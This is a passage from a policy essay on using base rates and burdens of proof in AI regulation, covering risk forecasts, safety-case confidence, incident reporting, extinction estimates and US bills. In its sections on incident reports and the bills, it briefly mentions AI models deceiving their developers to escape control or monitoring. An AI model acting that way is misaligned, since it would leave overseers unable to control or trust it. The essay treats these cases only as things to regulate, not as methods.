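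The historical record can hardly test these estimates, however. Murray and colleagues noted that the absence of recent biological attacks limits how high the risk can be. But by the rule of three, even if there had been no such epidemic in the 80 years since 1945, the yearly risk could still be as high as 3.7%, well above both of the experts' figures. And there may have been one. Many scientists suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 700,000 people, came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. One accidental epidemic in 80 years would be a rate of about 1.3% a year, four times the experts' baseline. So the baseline depends on what caused the 1977 pandemic and on which events are counted.

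Most of the study's participants expected AI to reach the virology threshold around 2030 or later, but testing that accompanied the study indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in April 2025. This error doesn't show that the 0.3% or the 1.5% is wrong, but a regulator using the same group's next forecast should take into account that the group expected the danger to arrive later than it did.

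Expert panels are also slow. A traditional Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, read each other's anonymous reasons and then revise, takes three or four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the people with panels of five AI "experts" with different assigned backgrounds. The panels predicted how well each AI agent had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the other agents' results. Their predictions correlated with the real scores at between 0.87 and 0.95, and generally improved as the panels received more relevant evidence.

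That is a good result for predicting benchmark scores, and the method takes minutes. But a predicted benchmark score can be checked against the real one, whereas nobody can observe the quantities a risk model needs, such as how much an AI model raises the success rate of real criminals. For those quantities, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare the AI panels with people. In one comparison, the AI panel differed from a human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. If two panels of specialists are that far apart, a single panel's estimate should come with a wide range, and an AI panel's agreement with one human panel is weak evidence that it is right.

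### How confident a safety case can be

Safety cases usually end in a yes-or-no claim, such as that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put a probability on whether such a claim is true. They took a small part of an inability argument about cybercrime, with seven components, and combined the confidence in each. When every component has to be true and they are independent, the probabilities multiply:

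0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

To be 95% confident in the whole argument, reviewers need to be about 99.3% confident in every part. If they were 95% sure of each part, they could be only 70% sure of the whole. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could reach 99.3% for claims that involve judgement about the future, and they expected a complete safety case, with many more parts, to be harder still. But they found that trying to produce the numbers improved the argument, because it forced them to state their doubts.

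Combining independent arguments can strengthen a safety case. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being right, and either one is enough to show safety, there is a 96% chance that at least one is right. But two arguments that rely on the same benchmark can fail together, so a developer would have to show that its arguments are independent.

Barrett and colleagues explain confidence with a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can be 95% confident. That 95% is a base rate because it comes from a record of earlier forecasts. Nobody has a similar record of AI safety cases and how they turned out, so Barrett and colleagues had to get their probabilities from a panel of AI models.

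By the rule of three, a developer would need more than 400 earlier claims of the same type, with no errors among them, to support 99.3% confidence in that type of claim. A perfect record of 40 claims would support only about 92.5%. No developer is likely to have hundreds of comparable claims soon, so a record of safety claims can't justify high confidence. A much shorter record can lower confidence. If 6 of 40 earlier claims proved wrong, a company that says it is 99% sure of a new one would need to explain why.

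This matters even when the claimed risk is tiny. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 million, and reviewers are 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, they think the chance could be 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then:

0.95 × 0.0000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005

The resulting risk is about 1 in 20,000, or 500 times the claimed 1 in 10 million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about estimates of very small risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), and suggested using journal retraction rates as a rough guide to how often scientific arguments are flawed. This base rate comes from a distant reference class, but for a claim of 1 in 10 million, even a very rough error rate is more informative than the claim itself.

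### Incident reports and the missing denominator

The four sets of rules will at least produce incident reports. Under the EU code, a developer that learns its model was involved in a death must report it within 10 days, or within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The report must describe the harm, the chain of events and the model. The code also calls for patterns from monitoring that seem connected to the incident. These can include data on near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

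These reports give the number of times something went wrong. To calculate a rate, a regulator also needs to know how many times it could have gone wrong, as in this invented example.

| | Incidents | Conversations | Rate per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 12 | 2 billion | 6 |
| Developer B | 3 | 100 million | 30 |

Developer A has four times as many incidents as the other developer but a fifth of the rate. A regulator who saw only the incident counts would investigate the wrong company. Counts can also mislead over time. If incidents double while use triples, that is a sign of improvement.

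None of the incident reports has to include the number of users, conversations or hours of operation. The EU's pre-release report does describe how people have used the model, and the code lists the number of users as a possible source of risk, so the AI Office has some basis for requesting that number. The American transparency reports must state a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not how much people use it. Waymo's crash figures are informative because the company also publishes how many miles its cars drive. Medical devices are similarly easier to assess because the FDA knows how many it has cleared.

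The incident counts are also limited as evidence. The state laws generally define a critical safety incident as one in which somebody has died or been hurt, or a catastrophe has occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. With a threshold that high, the yearly totals may well be zero for years, and without a denominator, the rule of three can't turn a zero into an upper bound on the incident rate. Near misses would give a regulator far more data, as the eroded seals could have done for NASA, but the state laws mostly don't require developers to report them.

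A rising count can also mean that a company has become better at detecting incidents. The developer with the best monitoring may report the most incidents, while one that hardly looks may report none. A regulator could only distinguish better detection from more frequent incidents by knowing how thoroughly each company monitors, for instance what share of conversations it covers.

Outsiders will see even less, because the three states exempt individual incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals. That protects trade secrets and probably makes companies more willing to report, but researchers won't be able to check whether models with a certain safeguard fail less often, because they won't know which incidents involved those models.

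The right denominator also depends on the harm. For manipulation, the number of conversations is reasonable. For a model that acts by itself, hours of operation would be better, and hours with access to something it could damage would be better still. For cyberattacks, exposure depends on how many criminals use the model, which no developer can count. Some of the most important denominators would therefore still be estimates, even if every company reported everything it knew.

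## When the technology has no informative past

Even complete incident reports would leave some claims about AI without a base rate. People who object that a new technology has no informative past may mean one of three things. The event may never have happened, such as human extinction caused by AI. The system may be unlike anything engineers have built, such as a fusion power plant. Or the event may be common, but its rate is changing so fast that last year's figure misleads, as with data breaches in Japan in October 2026. Regulators can do a lot about a changing rate and something about an unfamiliar system, but searching harder for a reference class mostly doesn't help with an event that has no precedent.

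### Extinction and the missing reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give a five-step argument that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

1. A government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify it to them. If it stops companies from releasing open models because of a 10% risk of extinction, it has to explain where the 10% comes from.

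2. Past cases cannot supply the number. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a matter of degree. The past is an excellent guide to coin tosses, and for car accidents the choice of data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. Forecasters of AI extinction have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

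3. Theory cannot supply it either. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid strike big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them. AI risk depends on future technology and on how governments respond, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

4. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and gave them months to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said practically zero.

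5. Track records cannot show whose judgement to trust. A forecaster who is good at elections has not shown any skill at predicting extinction, and the usual scoring rules barely penalise people who overstate tiny risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject policies that restrict AI development and choose ones that help even if the risk is negligible. They do not object to forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's score on a given test, because those can be checked often enough to build a track record.

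They illustrate the problem with scoring rules by imagining two forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, it would take on the order of 100 million questions to tell reliably which forecaster is better. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

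This set-up exaggerates the difficulty. If both forecasters answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and their luck on everything else would cancel out. On the same assumptions, distinguishing them with the logarithmic rule would then take about 100,000 questions, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%. A tournament of 1,000 such questions would be large but possible, and it would show who is good at forecasting events like coups or dam failures. The argument therefore depends on whether that skill carries over to AI, which nobody has shown.

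### Missing data is not evidence of safety

A record without disasters is reassuring only if a dangerous system would probably have caused one by now. As far as anyone knows, no system capable of wiping out humanity has ever run, so there have been no relevant trials, and the rule of three can't put a limit on the risk. The absence of past extinctions therefore gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 12% to one in a million, or the reverse.

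Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the risk, not that it is small, but their advice is less neutral than that argument. Their test rules out a policy that would do slight harm if the risk were negligible, even if it would do enormous good if the risk were 5%. A minister who follows their advice will make much the same choices as one who is sure the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on the essay made a similar point, asking why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The reader also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor predict restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an event with no reference class.

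Nor can a government avoid taking a position on the probability. Suppose a safety rule would cost £10 billion and halve the chance *p* of a catastrophe that would do £50 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if:

0.5 × p × £50,000 billion > £10 billion

p > 0.04%

A minister who rejects this rule is implicitly treating the risk as below 0.04%. Both medians from the tournament are well above that, so with these invented figures the roughly eightfold gap between them would not change the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can abuse this kind of calculation. Anyone who counts every human who might ever live can make the loss so large that any cost looks justified, however small *p* is. The calculation is more useful when the loss is finite and the break-even point isn't absurdly small.

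Another comment on the essay raises the problem that the probability of a harm depends on what people do about it. For anyone who wants a single number, this seems to me a harder problem than the missing data. Astronomers can leave human action out when they estimate the chance of an asteroid strike, and climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them. An estimate of extinction risk means little unless the forecaster states which safeguards it assumes. The biosecurity survey did this by giving separate figures with and without extra safeguards, and a regulator could require the same of everyone.

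If a regulator applied a base-rate requirement literally to extinction, it would have to reject both the critic's 12% and a developer's assurance that the risk is negligible, because neither has a past record to support it.

### How the tournament's forecasters did

Some of the tournament's near-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions, which 169 people answered. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

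| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. But the four results should count as fewer than four separate surprises, because they all depend on the same rapid improvement in language models.

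Forecasters made the opposite error about green technology, overestimating its progress. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. A regulator who corrected AI forecasts based on errors in forecasts about new technology in general would probably adjust them in the wrong direction.

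Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who trusts the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. But the results support their doubts about track records, because every correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and views of long-run risk was close to zero.

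Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend line. Extending a trend is about the simplest form of the outside view, with a quantity's own past values as the reference class. Well-informed people did not beat it after months of argument, which is decent evidence for using it wherever past values exist and the trend has not recently broken.

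### A power plant unlike any before it

Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so nobody knows how far the first one will run over budget. The UK Atomic Energy Authority faces this problem with STEP, its programme to build a prototype that would supply about 100 megawatts to the grid. In *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to fusion power plant cost estimates*, Brown, Lux and Cowan explain how the programme still intends to use the outside view. They concede that there may never be enough fusion plants for a statistical sample and that private fusion companies may refuse to share their costs.

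STEP's estimators therefore chose projects for their novelty and complexity. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), the reference class includes nuclear fission plants, space missions, major transport projects and large scientific facilities such as the particle physics laboratory CERN. It also includes a fusion project, the international ITER experiment in France. According to the paper, such mixed classes are the only pragmatic route to an evidence-based correction at this stage, but patterns of risk may not carry over from one field to another.

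This follows Kahneman and Tversky's advice to compare unlike projects by percentage overrun instead of by cost. The cost of a space telescope can't be used to predict the cost of a fusion magnet, but its overrun may help show how badly engineers underestimate the cost of things they have never made, provided that novelty causes the underestimate. If overruns come mostly from land purchases and local politics, the railways in the class are informative and the telescope isn't.

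The method has not yet given STEP the P80 or P90 cost estimates that a funder would most want. Nawal, Lux and colleagues report in *Fusion Power Plant Cost Modelling Uncertainties* that the programme lacks comparable projects and could give only cost ranges. Some ranges widened as the design matured, because the engineers learned how much they had not understood.

Nawal and colleagues also split the plant into parts, and these results are more useful. The plant as a whole has no precedent, but much of it is ordinary equipment. The costs of the magnets and the blanket, the layer that surrounds the hot fuel, are very uncertain. The range for the electrical systems is much narrower because transformers and cables come from mature markets.

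Officials could divide an AI project in the same way. Suppose a system is budgeted at £100 million (all figures here are invented). Data cleaning, training and integration account for £60 million, and similar work has overrun by 40% on average, so this part should cost £84 million. The new model accounts for the other £40 million, and officials can say only that it will overrun by between 50% and 300%, so it would cost £60 million to £160 million. The total is £144 million to £244 million. If they had treated the whole system as unprecedented, the range would have been £150 million to £400 million.

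Flyvbjerg claimed in 2006 that the outside view helps most on non-routine projects, where optimism is likely to be worst. Other work seems to contradict this. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) calls the method "not applicable" to nuclear plants with radically different designs. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives uplifts of 34% at P50 and 104% at P80, but only by assuming that a new dam is no more or less risky than earlier ones. One comparison in Cantarelli and colleagues' review favoured the outside view only when the reference projects closely matched the one being forecast.

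Most of the conflict disappears because Flyvbjerg used "non-routine" to mean projects that a particular organisation or place had never attempted before. A city's first metro is non-routine for that city, whose officials have no experience to temper their optimism, but many other cities have built metros. His claim probably holds for a hospital buying its first AI scheduling tool. It gives little support to using base rates for a model with abilities that no earlier model had, since those abilities are new to everyone.

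A reference class can mislead even when its projects are of the same type. Brown and colleagues report that consultants reviewing the budget for an Edinburgh tram line in 2004 used the new rail uplifts to estimate its cost at £357 million at P50 and £400 million at P80. The consultants warned that both figures were probably too low, because planning was at an earlier stage than the uplifts assumed. The line opened in 2014 at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices. The consultants could tell which way the mismatch would push the cost but not how far, and anyone who borrows a reference class for AI will probably face the same problem in most cases.

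### Rates that change within months

Japan's privacy regulator requires companies to report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. According to the regulator's counts in *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of the news site Nippon.com, companies reported 1,256 breaches in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, fewer than 200 a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds that there were 303 in September and that the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

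An official who wanted to forecast those 16 days on 30 September could have started from several base rates.

| Base rate used | Reports per day | Forecast for 1–16 October |
|---|---|---|
| Previous fiscal year | 3.4 | 55 |
| April to September 2026 | 6.9 | 111 |
| September 2026 | 10.1 | 162 |
| Actual result | 51.9 | 830 |

Fresher data gave a better forecast, but even September's figure was too low by a factor of five. The count is imperfect. One attack on a cloud provider can produce reports from many of its customers, so 830 reports do not mean 830 separate attacks, and the date of a report is not the date of the break-in. Many people suspect that AI tools helped the attackers, but this has not been established. Even so, the old rate is no longer safe to use. A company that told a regulator in October that its model added little to the baseline of cyberattacks would have been using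 an outdated baseline.

The pace of AI development has also changed. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

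People disagree about which rate to use from here. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user, interprets the break as a one-off. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the average over the slow and fast periods, between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, is a better guide than the rate from either period alone. That average is about twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one.

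The break may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, and that OpenAI admits to having tested the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change, and it would have to be a large error to produce a factor of seven. With only about nine months of data after the break, nobody can yet rule out either the catch-up or a lasting acceleration. A regulator should plan for both. ​

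### Ranges of probability

When a single base rate would be falsely precise, a claimant can report how much is unknown. Lohn (2026) explains how in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, using the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. Three reasonable questions about the next roll have different answers.

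| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence for a star? | One face certainly has a star | 1/6 |
| How likely is a star? | One of the three visible faces has a star | 1/3 |
| How far could a star be possible? | Two faces are certainly blank, so four could have stars | 4/6 |

Lohn calls the 1/6 the Belief and the 4/6 the Plausibility. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance. Suppose you now see a fourth face. If it is blank, the Belief stays at 1/6 and the Plausibility falls to 3/6. If it has a star, the Belief rises to 2/6 and the Plausibility stays at 4/6. Either way, the gap shrinks to 2/6. If the three faces that were hidden turn out to be one star and two blanks, the gap disappears, but the single probability is still 1/3, as it was when you had seen only half the die.

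For AI, Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance, with the three shares adding up to one. The probability of a catastrophe is then the share for it divided by the sum of the shares for and against. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could be assigning the same share to evidence for a catastrophe.

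| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

If the groups thought this way, they would agree on the case for catastrophe and disagree about the case against it. Nobody asked them, so the figures show only that groups can give probabilities 250-fold apart and still agree about part of the evidence. Researchers could settle the matter by asking each group how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

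The method has weaknesses. Suppose one expert is 15% confident in a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If the rest of their confidence represents ignorance, and they are independent, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1. If the rest of their confidence represents evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives 0.042 for both, while another gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Experts who have read the same articles aren't independent, so combining their estimates requires yet another formula. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, and that asking for a Belief still means trying to put a number on something nobody knows.

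An honest range for the probability of extinction might run from nearly zero to nearly one. That won't tell a minister what to do, but it does show that the decision rests on judgement. A developer would naturally cite the lower bound (the Belief) and a campaigner the upper bound (the Plausibility), so claimants should have to report both. Ranges are more useful when evidence can narrow them, as it can for how often a model deceives its users in tests.

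### Triggers for revision and expiry dates

A regulator can also accept a base rate on the condition that someone revises it if a specified event occurs. In Japan, for example, an official might have adopted September's rate of about 71 reports a week and promised to revise it if any week had twice as many. At October's average rate, the count would have passed 142 within three days. A threshold of 20% above the average would be too sensitive, because one attack on a cloud provider could push the count past it.

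OpenAI, through its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits on AI development, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, and a limit on loss would push companies to do more of it.

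Mowshowitz points out that in OpenAI's data, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while later training greatly improved the models. A trigger that relied on loss alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. A usable trigger needs several measures, including measures of what finished models can do.

An expiry date deals with slower change. If a rate is growing steadily, the oldest figure that stays within a given error is:

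maximum age = doubling time × log₂(1 + tolerated error)

Japan's reports per day roughly tripled between the previous fiscal year and September 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace, a regulator would have to replace the figure after a little over two months to keep its error below 25%. That rule would have been sensible but would have failed in October, so a fast-moving field needs a trigger for early replacement as well as an expiry date. Rates measured over short periods also require many events. Japan's regulator received hundreds of reports in a month, but a month of recalls of AI medical devices would include too few to support any rate.

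Safety cases need expiry dates for the same reason. Suppose a developer had measured the one-year buffer in Buhl and colleagues' example by pretraining loss, and had set its size in January 2026 from the previous three years of progress. At the rate of progress since February, the buffer would have lasted about seven weeks.

Expert forecasts go out of date too. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction dates from 2022, and Lohn was still quoting it in May 2026. Its age may not make it less reliable, since forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions was unrelated to their views on extinction. But anyone who relies on the estimate now should ask the same people again, because when they made it, they gave AI about a one in 43 chance of winning a gold medal in mathematics by 2025.

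## Who must prove what, and how a rule could be written

A regulator whose base rate is missing or out of date still has to make a decision. The result depends on the burden of proof, the rule about which side loses when there is too little evidence to settle the question. Without enough evidence, a system stays off the market if its developer has to show that it is safe, but is allowed on the market if the government has to show that it is dangerous. A base-rate requirement can therefore make regulation stricter or weaker, depending on the law it is added to.

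### A drug licence and two bills in Congress

American drug law puts the burden of proof on the company. Nobody can sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and too little information about safety is a ground for refusal. Before 1962, a company could start selling 60 days after it filed its safety tests, unless the FDA objected or took more time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA examiner, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly sending the application back for more data. After the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, Congress made approval compulsory.

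The old kind of deadline has reappeared in proposals for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, criticised a framework that would require developers to submit new models to CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI did not finish testing by the deadline. The framework would therefore ensure that testing was finished before release only when CAISI had enough staff to meet the deadline.

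In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The bill puts the burden of proof on the government. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators.

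The main rival is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would also make the government justify blocking a model, but would let the government act first. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could then ask for a hearing. The Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order there, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

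| | Drug licence | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must make the case | The company | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department |
| What it must show | The drug is safe and effective | "Adequate evidence" of an imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the draft's thresholds |
| Who decides | The FDA | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge |
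| Product's status during the argument | Off the market | Suspended for up to 45 days | On the market until the judge rules |
| How closely a court looks | Usually defers to the FDA's scientists | Overturns only arbitrary or unlawful final orders | Decides everything afresh |

Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. Over the summer, export controls had shut down two of its most advanced models after a hurried series of phone calls between officials and executives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, told critics that courts should guard such a power against abuse, but that the bar can't be so high that nobody uses the power when it is needed. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his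 reply in full and includes the objection that some AI disasters would be permanent, so officials should take a model down first and argue later.

The critics have the stronger argument, at least on the draft's wording. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public, but doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model on sale. The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos is also a discouraging precedent for making an American agency prove its case to a sceptical court. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, whose dangers nobody seriously disputed. A federal court threw out most of the ban in 1991, and the agency hardly used that power again until Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The FRONTIER Act instead guards against abuse by making orders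 expire. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding on current facts.

A base-rate requirement would have opposite effects in these systems. A drug-style licensing authority would treat "no comparable systems" as a gap for the applicant to fill. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could tell the judge that no model has caused a catastrophe of this size, and the department would have no record to counter that. In the FRONTIER Act, a clause on methods could bring in the requirement. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on a finding, a final order must include an assessment that applies them. A provisional order does not need one, which is sensible for an emergency.

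### The refusal threshold

Neither bill makes developers get a licence for each model, but the FRONTIER Act does contain a test that a licensing authority could use. Evaluators would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a system will either do harm of size *H*, with probability *p*, or bring a benefit of size *B*. A regulator should refuse it if:

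p × H > (1 − p) × B

Solving for *p* gives the refusal threshold:

p > B / (H + B)

If the harm would be £50 billion and the benefit £1 billion, the regulator should refuse the system when the probability of harm is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should therefore refuse a system that has a 97% chance of causing no harm.

By the rule of three, a developer would need about 150 comparable systems with no disaster among them to show, at the 95% level, that its risk is under the threshold. The exact figure is 152.

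| Harm | Benefit | Refusal threshold | Event-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 billion | £10 billion | 16.7% | 17 |
| £50 billion | £1 billion | 2.0% | 152 |
| £500 billion | £1 billion | 0.2% | 1,500 |

No frontier developer could meet the middle standard soon. If ten companies each released three models a year, they would need five years to produce 150 cases, and most of those models would be too closely related to count as independent trials. By then, the early models would also be poor evidence about the new ones.

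The next table applies the 2% threshold to four possible records. In each case, the side with the burden of proof must prove its point at the 95% level.

| Disasters among comparable systems | Developer must show the risk is below 2% | Government must show the risk is above 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 200 | Release | Release |
| 0 in 40 | Refuse | Release |
| 2 in 100 | Refuse | Release |
| 3 in 40 | Refuse | Refuse |

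The outcome in the two middle cases depends on who bears the burden of proof, and almost any real record of frontier models would look like one of them. With no disasters in 40 cases, the risk could plausibly be anything up to 7%. With two disasters in 100 cases, it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 6%.

A regulator could also drop the 95% standard and ask only for the best estimate of the risk. Suppose it starts by treating every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* cases without a disaster, its estimate would be 1/(n + 2), which falls below 1/51 after 50 cases instead of 152. The starting assumption is arbitrary, and a different one would change the estimate. But demanding 95% confidence is a policy choice in addition to the comparison of harm and benefit, and in this example it triples the evidence the developer needs.

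The benefit figure should be checked as carefully as the risk figure. If the £1 billion is a supplier's forecast and the true figure is 57% lower, as the harshest reading of the Copilot diaries would suggest, the threshold drops to 0.85% and the developer needs 350 clean cases. Large benefits can also justify very high risks. The FRONTIER Act counts any incident with more than $1 billion in damage as catastrophic, but if a popular model brought benefits of $10 billion, they would outweigh its risk even with a 90% chance of such an incident. That can hardly be the bill's intent, and it gives evaluators no method for checking the benefits.

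### Can a demand for evidence delay regulation?

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect some risks. They cite tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, which called for more research into harms that scientists already had good reason to expect. They also think the evidence on AI is biased, because developers choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study harms that have happened before than new ones. They still want policy to rest on evidence, and they think governments should start with 15 measures that would produce it, such as registering models, assessing risks independently and reporting incidents.

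A base-rate requirement would have affected their two precedents differently. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer, researchers had compared death rates among very large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, so the requirement would have hurt the tobacco companies. Climate change in 1985 was more like frontier AI. Nobody had a record of other planets warmed by industry, so the case rested on physics and early measurements, and a regulator who insisted on comparable past cases would have had to wait until the damage occurred. The requirement helps delay regulation mainly when the harm is new.

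In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues argue that AI policy should rely on scientific understanding rather than hype, and should speed up the production of evidence. They recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require more openness about safety practices, monitor harms afterwards and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

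The two articles recommend much the same first steps but differ over what a government should do about a severe harm in the meantime. Calling for "evidence-based" policy does little to resolve this, because it leaves open how much evidence is enough. If the possible harm is £50 billion and the benefit is £1 billion, a regulator needs only enough evidence to put the risk above 2% to justify acting, which is far less than a scientist needs to publish a finding. A cheaper rule needs even less evidence. An incident-reporting scheme that costs £10 million pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the £50 billion harm by 0.02 percentage points. The evidence a government demands should therefore depend on what the rule would cost if the fear proved wrong.

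### How often are warnings false?

If regulators require a track record for promises about AI, it seems fair to require one for warnings too. Both campaigners and industry issue warnings, and industry's predictions of ruinous compliance costs have a poor record.

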